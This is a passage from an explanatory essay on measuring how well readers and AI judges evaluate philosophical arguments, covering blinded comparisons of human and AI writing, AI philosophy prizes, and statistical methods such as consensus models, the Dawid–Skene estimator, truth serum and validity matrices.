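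Garcia and colleagues also tried to disguise the AI's writing. They had GPT-3.5 shorten one set of AI responses, add a few typos and imitate human examples, until the responses no longer differed significantly from the human ones in length or number of typos. A new group of readers still identified the source more often than chance, and still agreed less with the responses they attributed to AI. Their average accuracy was 0.93 standard deviations above chance, compared with 1.19 for the group that read the undisguised versions, so the disguise seems to have made the source only a little harder to identify.

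Other clues included first-person pronouns, which people used more often, and words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest a calculation of costs and benefits. A tester can easily change pronouns, but if AI systems count lives more often than people do, removing the calculation would change the argument itself. The only fair way to hide this clue is to include human-written arguments that reason in the same way.

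Even when blinding works, readers may be surprised by what they preferred. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues in which 16 philosophy scholars rated anonymised answers and gave interviews. In the interviews they consistently denied that AI had any philosophical standing, but in the blind ratings they credited its answers with the kind of originality usually associated with human philosophers. Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, wonders whether the scholars were partly changing their standards out of defensiveness. Their judgements might also be consistent. Many of their objections concerned understanding, embodiment and responsibility, and someone can believe that a machine lacks all of these and still find its answer original.

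AI judges can have the opposite problem. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined critiques from LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated arguments, that a human expert had given 0.1 or less. Before training, the paper's AI judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 critiques written by AI, but to only 10% of the 42 written by people. Fluent, confident AI prose might have raised the judge's scores.

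The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the dataset's makers had already filtered the AI-written critiques using other AI judges. The weak ones that remained were therefore partly selected for being easy to overrate, though the researchers think this selection was fairly weak. They also found that paraphrasing the critiques hardly changed the judge's ratings. If style was responsible, it must have been something that survives paraphrasing, such as how an AI organises a critique. So a tester who rewrites arguments in a common style should also check their structure, for example whether all the AI-written ones begin by summarising the opposing view.

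The result also matters for readers who use AI, because those who ask a judge like this one for help might accept weak AI-written arguments that they would have rejected on their own.

### Prizes for AI philosophy

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore are organising the AI Philosophy Competition, which will soon produce expert rankings of AI-written philosophy. According to *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026), the competition aims to gauge what AI can do in philosophy in a way that the profession can see for itself. Entrants could submit up to three essays by the end of October 2026, each with a report on how they produced it. The essays had to be mainly AI-generated, though some human guidance was allowed. A committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will award $6,000 for the best essays and up to $5,000 for creative methods, with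 results due at the end of January 2027.

The competition will show which AI-written essays these philosophers like best, but it won't compare human and AI philosophy blind, because there are no human-written essays and the judges know that every entry is mainly AI-generated. If knowing this makes them harsher, it could lower their opinion of every essay without changing the ranking, so the results would not reveal this bias. The judges' tastes could also affect the results. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* praises the panel but notes that it leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better.

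The entrants also affect the results. Every entry needs a human custodian, who can generate dozens of essays and submit the three that seem best. The competition therefore partly tests how well entrants evaluate AI-written philosophy. If entrants kept everything they generated, a panel could rank the essays blind to check whether each entrant had chosen well.

A prize from the Marc Sanders Foundation comes closer to blinding. For 2027 the foundation is offering two $20,000 prizes in the philosophy of mind, one for essays written without AI help and one for essays that may have used it. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that entrants to the second competition must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI. Its judges could therefore compare assisted and unassisted essays without knowing which is which. They might receive few unassisted ones,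 though, because authors who don't use AI can enter the first competition. A comparison between the winners of the two prizes would not be blind, and it could be skewed if authors who choose to work with AI differ in ability from those who don't.

*Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, proposes a test with three judges who have a background in philosophy. Each judge ranks four short summaries by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with the idea. Three of the ideas come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI, and the organiser tries to write the summaries so that the source isn't obvious. The AI succeeds if at least two judges rank its idea third or higher.

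The proposal's test is easy to pass. If the judges ranked the ideas at random, the AI would avoid last place with each judge 75% of the time and would pass overall 84% of the time. The requirement that the encyclopedia ideas be new to the judge is worth copying, because a reader who recognises a famous thought experiment already knows that philosophers take it seriously.

### Is the author's identity evidence?

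Blinding assumes that readers should judge an argument without considering who wrote it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who led the Dennett experiment, disputes this in a 2026 blog post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He argues that an expert's decision to write something is evidence that it is worth thinking about, even if an AI had produced exactly the same text. Readers have limited time and often can't check every detail, so they need evidence about how good an argument is likely to be before they study it. People pay attention to where an article was published for the same reason.

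Schwitzgebel also thinks experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. A philosopher who reads and agrees with an AI's draft doesn't make those choices, and may accept a word that is only approximately right. If so, rewriting every argument in a common style hides the author but also removes some of the precision that made the expert's version better.

A reader can have good reason to think better of an expert's argument than of an AI's, even if the two texts are identical. Suppose 30% of experts' arguments on some topic are good, compared with 10% of an AI's. Suppose also that a reader is four times as likely to form a favourable impression of a good argument as of a bad one. A favourable impression then raises the odds that an expert's argument is good from 3:7 to 12:7, or a probability of about 63%. For an AI's argument, it raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or about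 31%.

In this calculation, the factor of four reflects the reader's skill at evaluating arguments, and the difference between 30% and 10% reflects background knowledge about authors. Blinding keeps that knowledge from affecting the ranking, so that the test measures skill. Two readers with the same background knowledge may differ greatly in skill, and without blinding, someone who always prefers the human-written argument could do fairly well without reading anything. Authorship matters less as the reader's judgement improves. With a factor of 100, the two probabilities would be about 98% and 92%.

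Several philosophers replied to Schwitzgebel in the comments on Daily Nous. Dale Miller agreed that authorship is useful when deciding whether to read an unknown paper found online, but thought that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that authorship then hardly matters. Another commenter answered that published papers vary a lot in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic much more than the referees. Eli Alshanetsky objected that nobody can reliably verify whether a human wrote a submission, so a journal that required human authorship would have to rely on promises and editors' suspicions.

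Humans and AI can also share the work of writing a paper. *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* describes a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* that Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote. Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. By Schwitzgebel's reasoning, Goldstein's contribution would presumably deserve some weight, but labelling the paper only "AI-written" would hide it.

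A philosopher who had experimented with Claude described struggling to follow a passage and having no confidence that it made sense. With human authors, the philosopher had always assumed that a difficult passage would be worth the effort. Blinding therefore changes how people read as well as how they judge. Readers who don't know the source may work hard on a passage that turns out to be nonsense, or give up on one that an expert wrote with care. People usually know when they have asked an AI for an argument, so a fully blinded test may not measure how well they would evaluate it in practice.

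The tester can deal with this by having one group of readers rank arguments without authorship labels and another rank the same arguments with accurate ones. Experts who don't know the sources supply the reference ranking, so that their opinions of AI can't influence it. If Schwitzgebel is right that authorship is useful evidence, the readers with labels should agree with the experts more closely. If they agree less closely, they are giving authorship too much weight or weighing it in the wrong direction.

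The answer may change with time. Schwitzgebel's argument depends on human experts thinking better than language models do. One commenter questioned this assumption, and it will become harder to defend as the models improve. If AI systems come to write better philosophy than most experts, the same reasoning will favour AI-written arguments, and readers who still rate them lower for being AI-written will judge arguments less accurately with authorship labels than without them.

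## Estimating skill from the readers' answers alone

A tester may have no planted flaws or expert panel to check readers' answers against, perhaps because nobody can agree on who the experts are. The answers alone still contain some evidence of skill, because skilled readers should tend to agree with one another, reach the same verdict when they judge the same argument twice, and avoid contradicting themselves.

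Anthropologists often face this problem. An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious doesn't know what people there believe, or which of them know the most about illness. *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) shows how to estimate both from the same answers. The method works because knowledge produces agreement. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986), an earlier paper on the same method, illustrates this with tennis. Players give the same answers to questions about tennis because they know the game, while people who have never played have to guess, and their guesses differ.

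### Three readers and no key

Suppose readers label each argument "flawed" or "sound". Reader i knows the right answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of either label. If two readers both know the answer, they are certain to match. If at least one of them is guessing, they match half the time. Their match rate M is therefore

M = DᵢDⱼ + ½(1 − DᵢDⱼ)

which rearranges to

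2M − 1 = DᵢDⱼ

The tester can observe M without knowing any of the answers. One pair of readers gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough, but three readers form three pairs:

| Pair | Match rate M | 2M − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers 1 and 2 | 74% | D₁D₂ = 0.48 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 70% | D₁D₃ = 0.40 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 65% | D₂D₃ = 0.30 |

Multiplying D₁D₂ by D₁D₃ and dividing by D₂D₃ leaves D₁²:

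D₁² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

So D₁ = 0.8, D₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and D₃ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. Reader 1 knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so Reader 1 judges 90% of the arguments correctly. Readers 2 and 3 judge 80% and 75% correctly.

These estimates need a lot of data. If the match rates come from 100 arguments, each D has a standard error of roughly 0.12, so the tester couldn't confidently say that reader 2 is better than reader 3. More readers help, because ten readers form 45 pairs, which give 45 equations for only ten values of D. No set of values will fit all 45 equations exactly, so Batchelder and Romney look for the values that come closest.

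Once the tester has estimated each D, they can work out the most likely answer key. Reader 1 is right 90% of the time, so their verdict counts for odds of 9 to 1. For readers 2 and 3, the odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. If reader 1 calls an argument flawed and the other two call it sound, the odds that it is sound are 4 × 3 to 9, a probability of about 57%. If D₃ were only 0.3, reader 1's verdict would outweigh the other two.

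A few readers are enough if they are skilled. Batchelder and Romney calculate that when the average D is 0.7, nine people can settle 95% of the questions with at least 99% confidence. When the average is 0.5, it takes 23. These numbers are minimums because the calculation assumes that each person's D is known exactly.

### What the method assumes

The method assumes that every argument has one correct verdict, the same for all readers, and that readers make their mistakes independently. If an argument is flawed, knowing that reader 1 called it sound should not help you predict reader 2's verdict. This second assumption fails if readers copy each other or share a misunderstanding.

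The simplest form of the model also treats all the arguments as equally difficult. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm, but they warn against relying on the inferred answer to any single question.

The assumption of unbiased guessing matters more for a test of philosophical arguments, because some readers are much more suspicious than others. If three people who understand nothing each flag 90% of the arguments at random, any two of them will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The formula then gives DᵢDⱼ = 0.64 for each pair, and so an estimated D of 0.8 for each person.

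Batchelder and Romney solve this by using the covariance of two readers' verdicts instead of their match rate. The covariance is the share of arguments that both readers flag, minus the share that both would flag by chance. For the random readers it is about 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, which correctly shows no skill. In general,

covariance = π(1 − π)DᵢDⱼ

where π is the share of arguments that really are flawed. The tester may not know π, but it affects every reader's estimate by the same factor, so the ranking of readers doesn't depend on it.

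### Tests with known answers

To check the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. They estimated each student's competence from the match rates alone, then compared the estimates with scores based on the real answers. The correlation was 0.93, and the inferred answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. A key inferred from only four of the students, two strong and two weak, was right on 37. In two multiple-choice psychology exams, the correlations between estimated competence and actual scores were 0.98 and 0.89.

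These results are impressive, but people who don't know a piece of trivia mostly guess, so their mistakes are scattered. In philosophy, people who are wrong often have a reason for their answer, and others may share it.

### When readers share a mistake

The students' inferred key got one question wrong, which stated that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students answered "true", so the method inferred that "true" was correct.

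In a more serious case, 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious ones. Their answers fitted the model very well, and it classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Yet 17 of the 24 said that polio isn't contagious, so the inferred answer key almost certainly contains that error. An anthropologist could accept this, because the aim was to find out what people in the town believed, but someone testing readers of philosophy wants to know who is right.

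Shared mistakes can also reverse the ranking of readers. Suppose readers 2 and 3 are exactly as accurate as before, but the same teacher taught both of them to distrust arguments from analogy. They are now wrong together about 15% of the arguments instead of 5%, so they match on 85% instead of 65%. Reader 1 matches each of them as often as before. The estimates become:

| | True D | Estimated D |
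|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Reader 2 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Reader 3 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

The best reader now ranks last. No one could detect the problem from the answers alone, because three equations with three unknowns can be solved exactly in both cases.

A larger group allows a partial check of the model. If the model is right, a single factor, competence, should explain nearly all the variation in who agrees with whom. Romney and colleagues look for a first factor several times as large as the second and with the same sign for everyone. In the general-knowledge test, it was about five times as large. This check can expose a clique within the group, but not a mistake that everybody makes.

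Even when the model fits perfectly, the answers alone cannot show whether a group is usually right or usually wrong. Batchelder and Romney prove that the general form of the model fits the data exactly as well if you reverse every answer in the key and swap each reader's hit rate with their false-alarm rate. The practical solution is to assume that most readers do better than chance. That assumption is safe for general knowledge, but less so for arguments that an AI has selected because they fool people.

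AI assistance creates shared mistakes too. If every reader accepts the same AI's verdicts, they will all match on 100% of the arguments and each will get a perfect D of 1, however often the AI is wrong. Using different AIs may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer, and estimated the number of independent votes that the nine were worth:

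effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they agreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes part of this problem to language models' shared training data and methods. Readers who each consult a different chatbot could therefore still pick up many of the same errors. The tester should at least record which AI each reader used and collect some verdicts before readers consult any AI.

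### Estimating separate error rates

The model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) can show whether someone's mistakes come from being too harsh or too lenient, which a single number D cannot. Dawid and Skene originally developed it for medical records in which nobody knows the patient's true condition.

The input is each reader's verdict on each argument, and there can be more than two verdicts, such as "sound", "fixable" and "fatally flawed". The output is a table of error rates for each reader, showing for instance how often they call fixable arguments fatally flawed, along with a probability for each possible verdict on each argument. A computer can find these in a few steps:

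1. Take the majority verdict on each argument as a provisional key.
2. Estimate every reader's error rates against that key.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each verdict is to be correct.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Readers A and B from the planted-flaw test illustrate the third step. A flags 80% of flawed arguments and 40% of sound ones, and B flags 60% and 10%. Suppose half of all arguments are flawed. If only A flags an argument, the odds that it is flawed are (0.8 / 0.4) × (0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.89, a probability of 47%. If only B flags it, the odds are (0.2 / 0.6) × (0.6 / 0.1) = 2, or 67%. B's objection is stronger evidence of a flaw because B rarely objects to sound arguments.

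The model still assumes that readers' errors are independent given the true verdict. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. Even when it has the correct accuracy for each judge, a method that assumes independence chooses the wrong answer, because it counts the two similar judges' matching votes as separate pieces of evidence. In Kohli's experiments, Dawid and Skene's method and other established ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

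In philosophy, the model's estimates might also reflect readers' schools of thought rather than the soundness of the arguments. The model divides the arguments into whichever hidden groups best explain the readers' verdicts. If ethical theory explains those verdicts better than the quality of the reasoning does, the model will label the arguments that the dominant school favors as "sound", and other readers will appear to make many errors.

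### Rating the same argument twice

The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index doesn't use agreement between readers at all. Its name comes from the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, who reasoned that an expert should see differences between cases and should judge the same case in the same way each time. The index is

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Its input is one reader's ratings of a set of arguments, with each argument rated at least twice, and its output is a single number for that reader. In a simple version, discrimination is the variance of the reader's average ratings across the arguments, and inconsistency is the average variance between repeated ratings of the same argument. For example, suppose two readers rate four arguments twice on a ten-point scale:

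| | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Argument 3 | Argument 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader C | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 6 | 9, 8 | 6.67 | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| Reader D | 5, 7 | 6, 4 | 6, 8 | 7, 5 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

C separates the arguments clearly and gives each one nearly the same rating every time. D's ratings of a single argument vary more than D's averages for different arguments, so they contain little information. Taking the ratio matters because someone who rates everything 5 is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate between arguments at all.

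Some evidence from anthropology suggests that consistent people tend to know more. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which James Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the manioc varieties. Those who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster repeated the test. But the Aguaruna have shared names for manioc plants, while philosophers have no comparable agreement on which arguments are good.

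The index can greatly overrate a reader who consistently judges arguments by the wrong feature. A committed utilitarian who gives 9 to every argument with a utilitarian conclusion and 2 to every other argument will have very high discrimination and almost no inconsistency. Someone who rates arguments by length will score equally well. The tester can catch some of these readers by including arguments of different quality for the same conclusion, but only if the tester has another way to know which arguments are better.

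Repeating the test is also harder with philosophical arguments than with manioc plants. Readers may remember an argument and repeat their earlier rating, so the tester needs to reword the argument or wait several months. If the tester waits, a thoughtful reader may have changed their mind for a good reason, and the index will count that as inconsistency.

### Asking readers to predict one another

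Methods that rely on agreement usually miss cases where the minority is right. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a behavioural economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which can credit a minority answer. People give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. Prelec and colleagues later used the same two inputs for a simpler rule, which chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

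In a standard example, people answer whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict how others will answer. Many wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but realise that many others will say yes. Everyone therefore predicts few "no" answers, and "no" turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

A subtle philosophical flaw could produce the same pattern. Suppose 65% of readers call an argument sound and 35% call it flawed. The first group predicts that 20% of readers will say "flawed". Those who found the flaw know it is easy to miss, so they predict 30%. The average prediction is 0.65 × 20% + 0.35 × 30% = 23.5%. The actual figure, 35%, is higher than predicted, so the rule selects "flawed" even though most readers disagree.

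The truth serum turns this into a score for each reader:

score = ln(actual share giving your answer / predicted share) + accuracy of your own predictions

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the readers' predictions, and the second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. In the example, readers who said "flawed" score about 0.42 − 0.01 = 0.41, and those who said "sound" score about −0.16 − 0.06 = −0.22. Like reciprocal scoring, this is a form of peer prediction. Prelec showed that, under certain assumptions, readers do best by giving their honest opinion if everyone else does. One assumption is that readers start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, which is hard to accept when one reader is a Kantian and another is a utilitarian.

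The rule can also favor an answer only because respondents know little about their community's views. In the 2009 PhilPapers metasurvey, philosophers' average guess overestimated support for the view that aesthetic value is subjective by 22 points, so the rule would have selected the view that it is objective. Their guess for two-boxing on Newcomb's problem was 0.4 points too high, so the rule would have selected one-boxing. It would be odd to settle either dispute this way. Philosophers may misjudge their colleagues' views about beauty because they seldom discuss it with them, not because those who believe in objective beauty have seen something the others missed.

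### Checking whether answers fit together

A tester can also look for contradictions among one reader's answers. The ACCoRD benchmark (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) does this for AI systems. Cooper and colleagues ask one copy of a model how probable a claim A is, and ask another copy how probable it is that A and B are both true. Whatever A and B are, the answers should satisfy

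P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

because A is true in every case where both are. The benchmark contains almost 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, some of which concern preferences instead of probabilities. AI models wrote all of them, but only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves count towards a model's score in their index.

Human readers could answer similar questions about an argument:

| Questions for the reader | Constraint |
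|---|---|
| How likely is it that the argument is flawed? That it is flawed but easy to repair? | The first probability is at least as high as the second. |
| How likely is it that the objection succeeds? That it fails? | The two probabilities add up to 100%. |
| How likely is it that both premises are true? That at least one is false? | The two probabilities add up to 100%. |
| How likely is it that all the premises of this valid argument are true? That its conclusion is? | The conclusion is at least as likely as the premises together. |

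Each violation can be scored by its size. If a reader gives a 40% chance that an argument is flawed and a 55% chance that it is flawed but easy to repair, the violation is 15 percentage points. If the reader were willing to bet at those odds, someone could sell them a $1 bet on the second claim for 55 cents, buy a $1 bet on the first from them for 40 cents, and be sure of gaining at least 15 cents.

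Two copies of an AI model can answer related questions separately, but a person remembers the first question and can adjust the second answer to fit. The tester should therefore put related questions in different sessions, with many other questions in between. People also interpret questions in context. Someone who sees "flawed but easy to repair" may take plain "flawed" to mean "beyond repair", in which case their two answers don't really conflict. To avoid this, the tester should define the terms and try out each pair of questions before using it.

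Cooper and colleagues treat a model's inconsistent answers to a set of questions as a good sign that its reasoning about them cannot be trusted by default. The same is true of people, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. A perfect reader would have no violations, but neither would a reader who answers 50% to every question in the table, or a dogmatist whose answers are consistent.

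Consistency also doesn't show which answer to change. A reader might give the premises of a valid argument a 60% chance of all being true, but its conclusion only a 5% chance. They could remove the contradiction by becoming more confident in the conclusion or less confident in the premises. Philosophers often disagree about which to do, and either change can make the answers consistent.

### Scoring readers from rival schools

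All methods that look for one hidden key have trouble when readers belong to schools with different standards. Suppose 12 utilitarians and 8 Kantians judge 100 arguments. All 20 readers are equally good by their own school's standards, with a D of 0.8. The two schools' keys agree on 60 arguments and disagree on the other 40.

Two readers from the same school will match on 82% of the arguments, and two from different schools on about 56%. Fitting a single key to these match rates gives very different scores to readers who are equally skilled by their own standards:

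| Group | Readers | D by their own school's standards | Estimated D with a single key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians | 12 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Kantians | 8 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| Utilitarians | 18 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Kantians | 2 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

When there are 8 Kantians, the first factor is less than twice as large as the second, which warns the tester of a problem. When there are only 2, the first factor is more than nine times as large as the second, so the data pass the check and the two Kantians look incompetent.

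People who collect ratings of arguments sometimes remove such readers before anyone can notice them. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 datasets on argument quality and finds three whose makers excluded raters for disagreeing with the others. Only 24 include each person's ratings. Romberg and colleagues argue that more than one assessment of the same argument can be valid, although they accept that some disagreement has other causes. A tester should at least keep every reader's verdicts and ask about their philosophical views, so that they can look for schools later.

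Low agreement doesn't always mean that people belong to different schools of thought. The people in the Guatemalan town also sorted the diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, and this time the first two factors were almost the same size. Romney and colleagues wondered whether the sample mixed two groups with different beliefs, so they analysed the 12 people who seemed most likely to form one of the groups. Even those 12 had no shared answer key, and the researchers concluded that people in the town had no coherent shared beliefs on the subject.

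A tester who thinks they have found two philosophical schools among the readers can split the arguments into halves and group the readers separately on each half. If the same people end up together both times, the groups are stable, but they still might not be philosophical schools. For example, one group may just be stricter, which the tester can check by comparing how often each group flags arguments.

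If the schools are real, the tester has to decide whether to score everyone by one school's key or score each reader within their own school. Using the larger school's key rewards readers for belonging to the majority, which would change if the tester recruited in a different department. Scoring within schools avoids this, but it measures only how well a reader applies the school's standards. Experienced astrologers could all score highly this way if they agreed closely about how to read a horoscope.

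As a compromise, the tester could estimate a separate key for each school and give a common score only for the arguments on which the keys agree. In the example, both groups would have a D of 0.8 on those 60 arguments. The tester could then ask readers to judge the other 40 twice, once by utilitarian standards and once by Kantian ones. A Kantian who can tell which objections should worry a utilitarian understands the arguments better than one who dismisses them all, and judging by both standards would let them show this without giving up their own view.

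None of this determines which school is right about the 40 disputed arguments. A tester who wants to rank utilitarians against Kantians on those arguments needs evidence beyond the readers' answers. Without it, the tester should report skill within each school and not combine the results into a single ranking.

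## Combining the tests and checking them against questions with known answers

A tester can give the same readers several of these tests and compare the results. If tests based on planted flaws, an expert panel and forecasts of later opinion all measure how well people evaluate philosophical arguments, readers who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The tester can also add questions with provable answers and see whether the same readers get those right.

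### Do the tests measure the same skill?

The standard way to compare tests comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). The two psychologists point out that a score depends partly on the trait being tested and partly on the method used. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy and for honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have been rating how much they liked each other.

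Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with a very different way of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it agrees less closely with measures of other traits. They describe a test of "social intelligence" that lacked discriminant validity. Its subtests on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness, at 0.31 to 0.48.

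A philosophy test could turn out to be a vocabulary test in the same way, or a measure of general reasoning, or of how far readers share the testers' opinions. To find out, the tester measures these things in the same readers. The correlations in this table are invented:

| | Planted flaws | Expert panel | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.45 | | |
| Forecasts | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
| Vocabulary | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
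| Reasoning puzzles | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planted grammar mistakes | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Agreement with the testers' opinions | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The three philosophy tests correlate with one another at 0.35 to 0.45, and nearly all the other correlations are lower. The row on grammar mistakes is a check for an effect of the method, since patient readers may catch more planted errors of any kind. If the planted-flaw score measures more than patience, it should correlate more strongly with the other philosophy tests than with the grammar test. It does, though the difference is small for forecasts.

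The 0.50 correlation is a problem because it means that readers who share the testers' opinions tend to score higher on the panel test, perhaps because the testers chose experts who think as they do. But shared opinions can't explain why the panel scores correlate with the planted-flaw scores, which hardly depend on opinions. Controlling for opinions even raises that correlation slightly, from 0.45 to 0.49. The panel scores seem to reflect both skill and opinion, so the testers should recruit a more varied panel before using its scores.

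Agreement between two tests is good evidence only if the tests are independent. If the same five philosophers rate the arguments for one test and set the correct order for a blinded ranking, readers who know those philosophers' tastes will do well on both.

When the tests agree, the tester can combine them by converting each score to standard deviations above or below the average reader's and averaging the converted scores. The formula for adding experts to a panel also applies here. Three tests with an average correlation of 0.40 give a combined score with a reliability of about 0.67, because some of the errors specific to each test cancel out. Anything the three tests share counts as skill in this formula, including any vocabulary they all require.

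The tests may also disagree. Campbell and Fiske list the possible reasons: neither test works, only one works, or the trait isn't a single trait. The last is quite likely in philosophy, since finding an invalid step and judging how much an objection matters may be separate skills. In that case the tester should report separate scores, because an average wouldn't describe anyone's abilities very well.

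### An example from research on rationality

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with tests of rationality. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people four of these tests along with ten tests of cognitive ability. One of the four, the conjunction test, checks whether people realise that two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Its correlations with three other tests were:

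| Test | Observed | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes (do people ignore statistics when a description fits a stereotype?) | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Wason selection (do people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong?) | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Raven's matrices (pattern puzzles that measure intelligence) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The observed figures give a mixed picture. The conjunction test agrees more with one rationality test than with the intelligence test, but less with the other. Short tests are noisy, though, and noise lowers every correlation. These rationality tests had reliabilities between 0.44 and 0.69. The figures in the last column come from a standard correction:

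corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

For the first row this is 0.49 / √(0.69 × 0.46), or about 0.87. The correction makes the first two rationality tests look almost interchangeable, but the Wason test still correlates less with the conjunction test than the intelligence test does. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the original method for ignoring measurement error and lacking formal significance tests. Their version uses several items for each trait to estimate the error, then tests each comparison for significance.

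The fourth rationality test asked for probabilities, such as the chance that someone with a positive test result has skin cancer. People who did better on the other tests gave less accurate answers on this one. Burgoyne and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, which was reasonable but made the remaining three tests look more like measures of a single ability. They estimated that this ability correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, so the two overlap only partly.

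Someone designing a philosophy test might expect a similar overlap. Myside bias, the tendency to evaluate claims in favour of one's own opinions, could be an exception. Burgoyne and colleagues cite earlier research that found it was unrelated to cognitive ability.

No set of comparisons can show that a test measures only philosophical skill. The tester can rule out vocabulary and skill at reasoning puzzles as explanations for the scores, but not a trait that nobody measured, such as how much the reader enjoys arguing.

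### Anchor items

Readers could do consistently well on all these tests and still be wrong about philosophy if the experts and test makers make the same mistakes. Anchor items are questions that look philosophical but have provable answers, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

The best existing collection is DTBench, which Emery Cooper and colleagues built to test AI models. It has 407 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which a reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked every answer. Epoch AI reports that random guessing would score 40%. Someone who scores 70% may therefore know only half the answers, since (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5.

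Here is how such a question could work. Whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem is a matter of dispute, but what a particular theory recommends is not. Evidential decision theory says to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Suppose the predictor is right only 51% of the time, whichever choice people make. Then:

- Expected winnings given one box: 0.51 × $1,000,000 = $510,000
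- Expected winnings given two boxes: 0.49 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $491,000

The theory still recommends taking one box, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05%. Even a philosopher who thinks the theory is badly mistaken can correctly identify what it recommends.

The tester turns the question into a test of evaluation by asking an AI to argue for the wrong answer. The AI might write that 51% is barely better than tossing a coin, so the prediction is almost worthless and someone following the theory should take the extra thousand dollars. Readers have to notice that even a small difference in probability is worth a lot when the prize is a million dollars. Testers can write anchor items about voting rules, probability and formal logic in the same way.

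DTBench also contains 130 questions without correct answers, including whether to take one box or two. Epoch AI leaves them out of the scores, but a tester could use them to check the anchor items for bias. If one-boxers do much better than two-boxers on the questions with provable answers, the wording may favour one-boxers, or one-boxers may have studied more decision theory.

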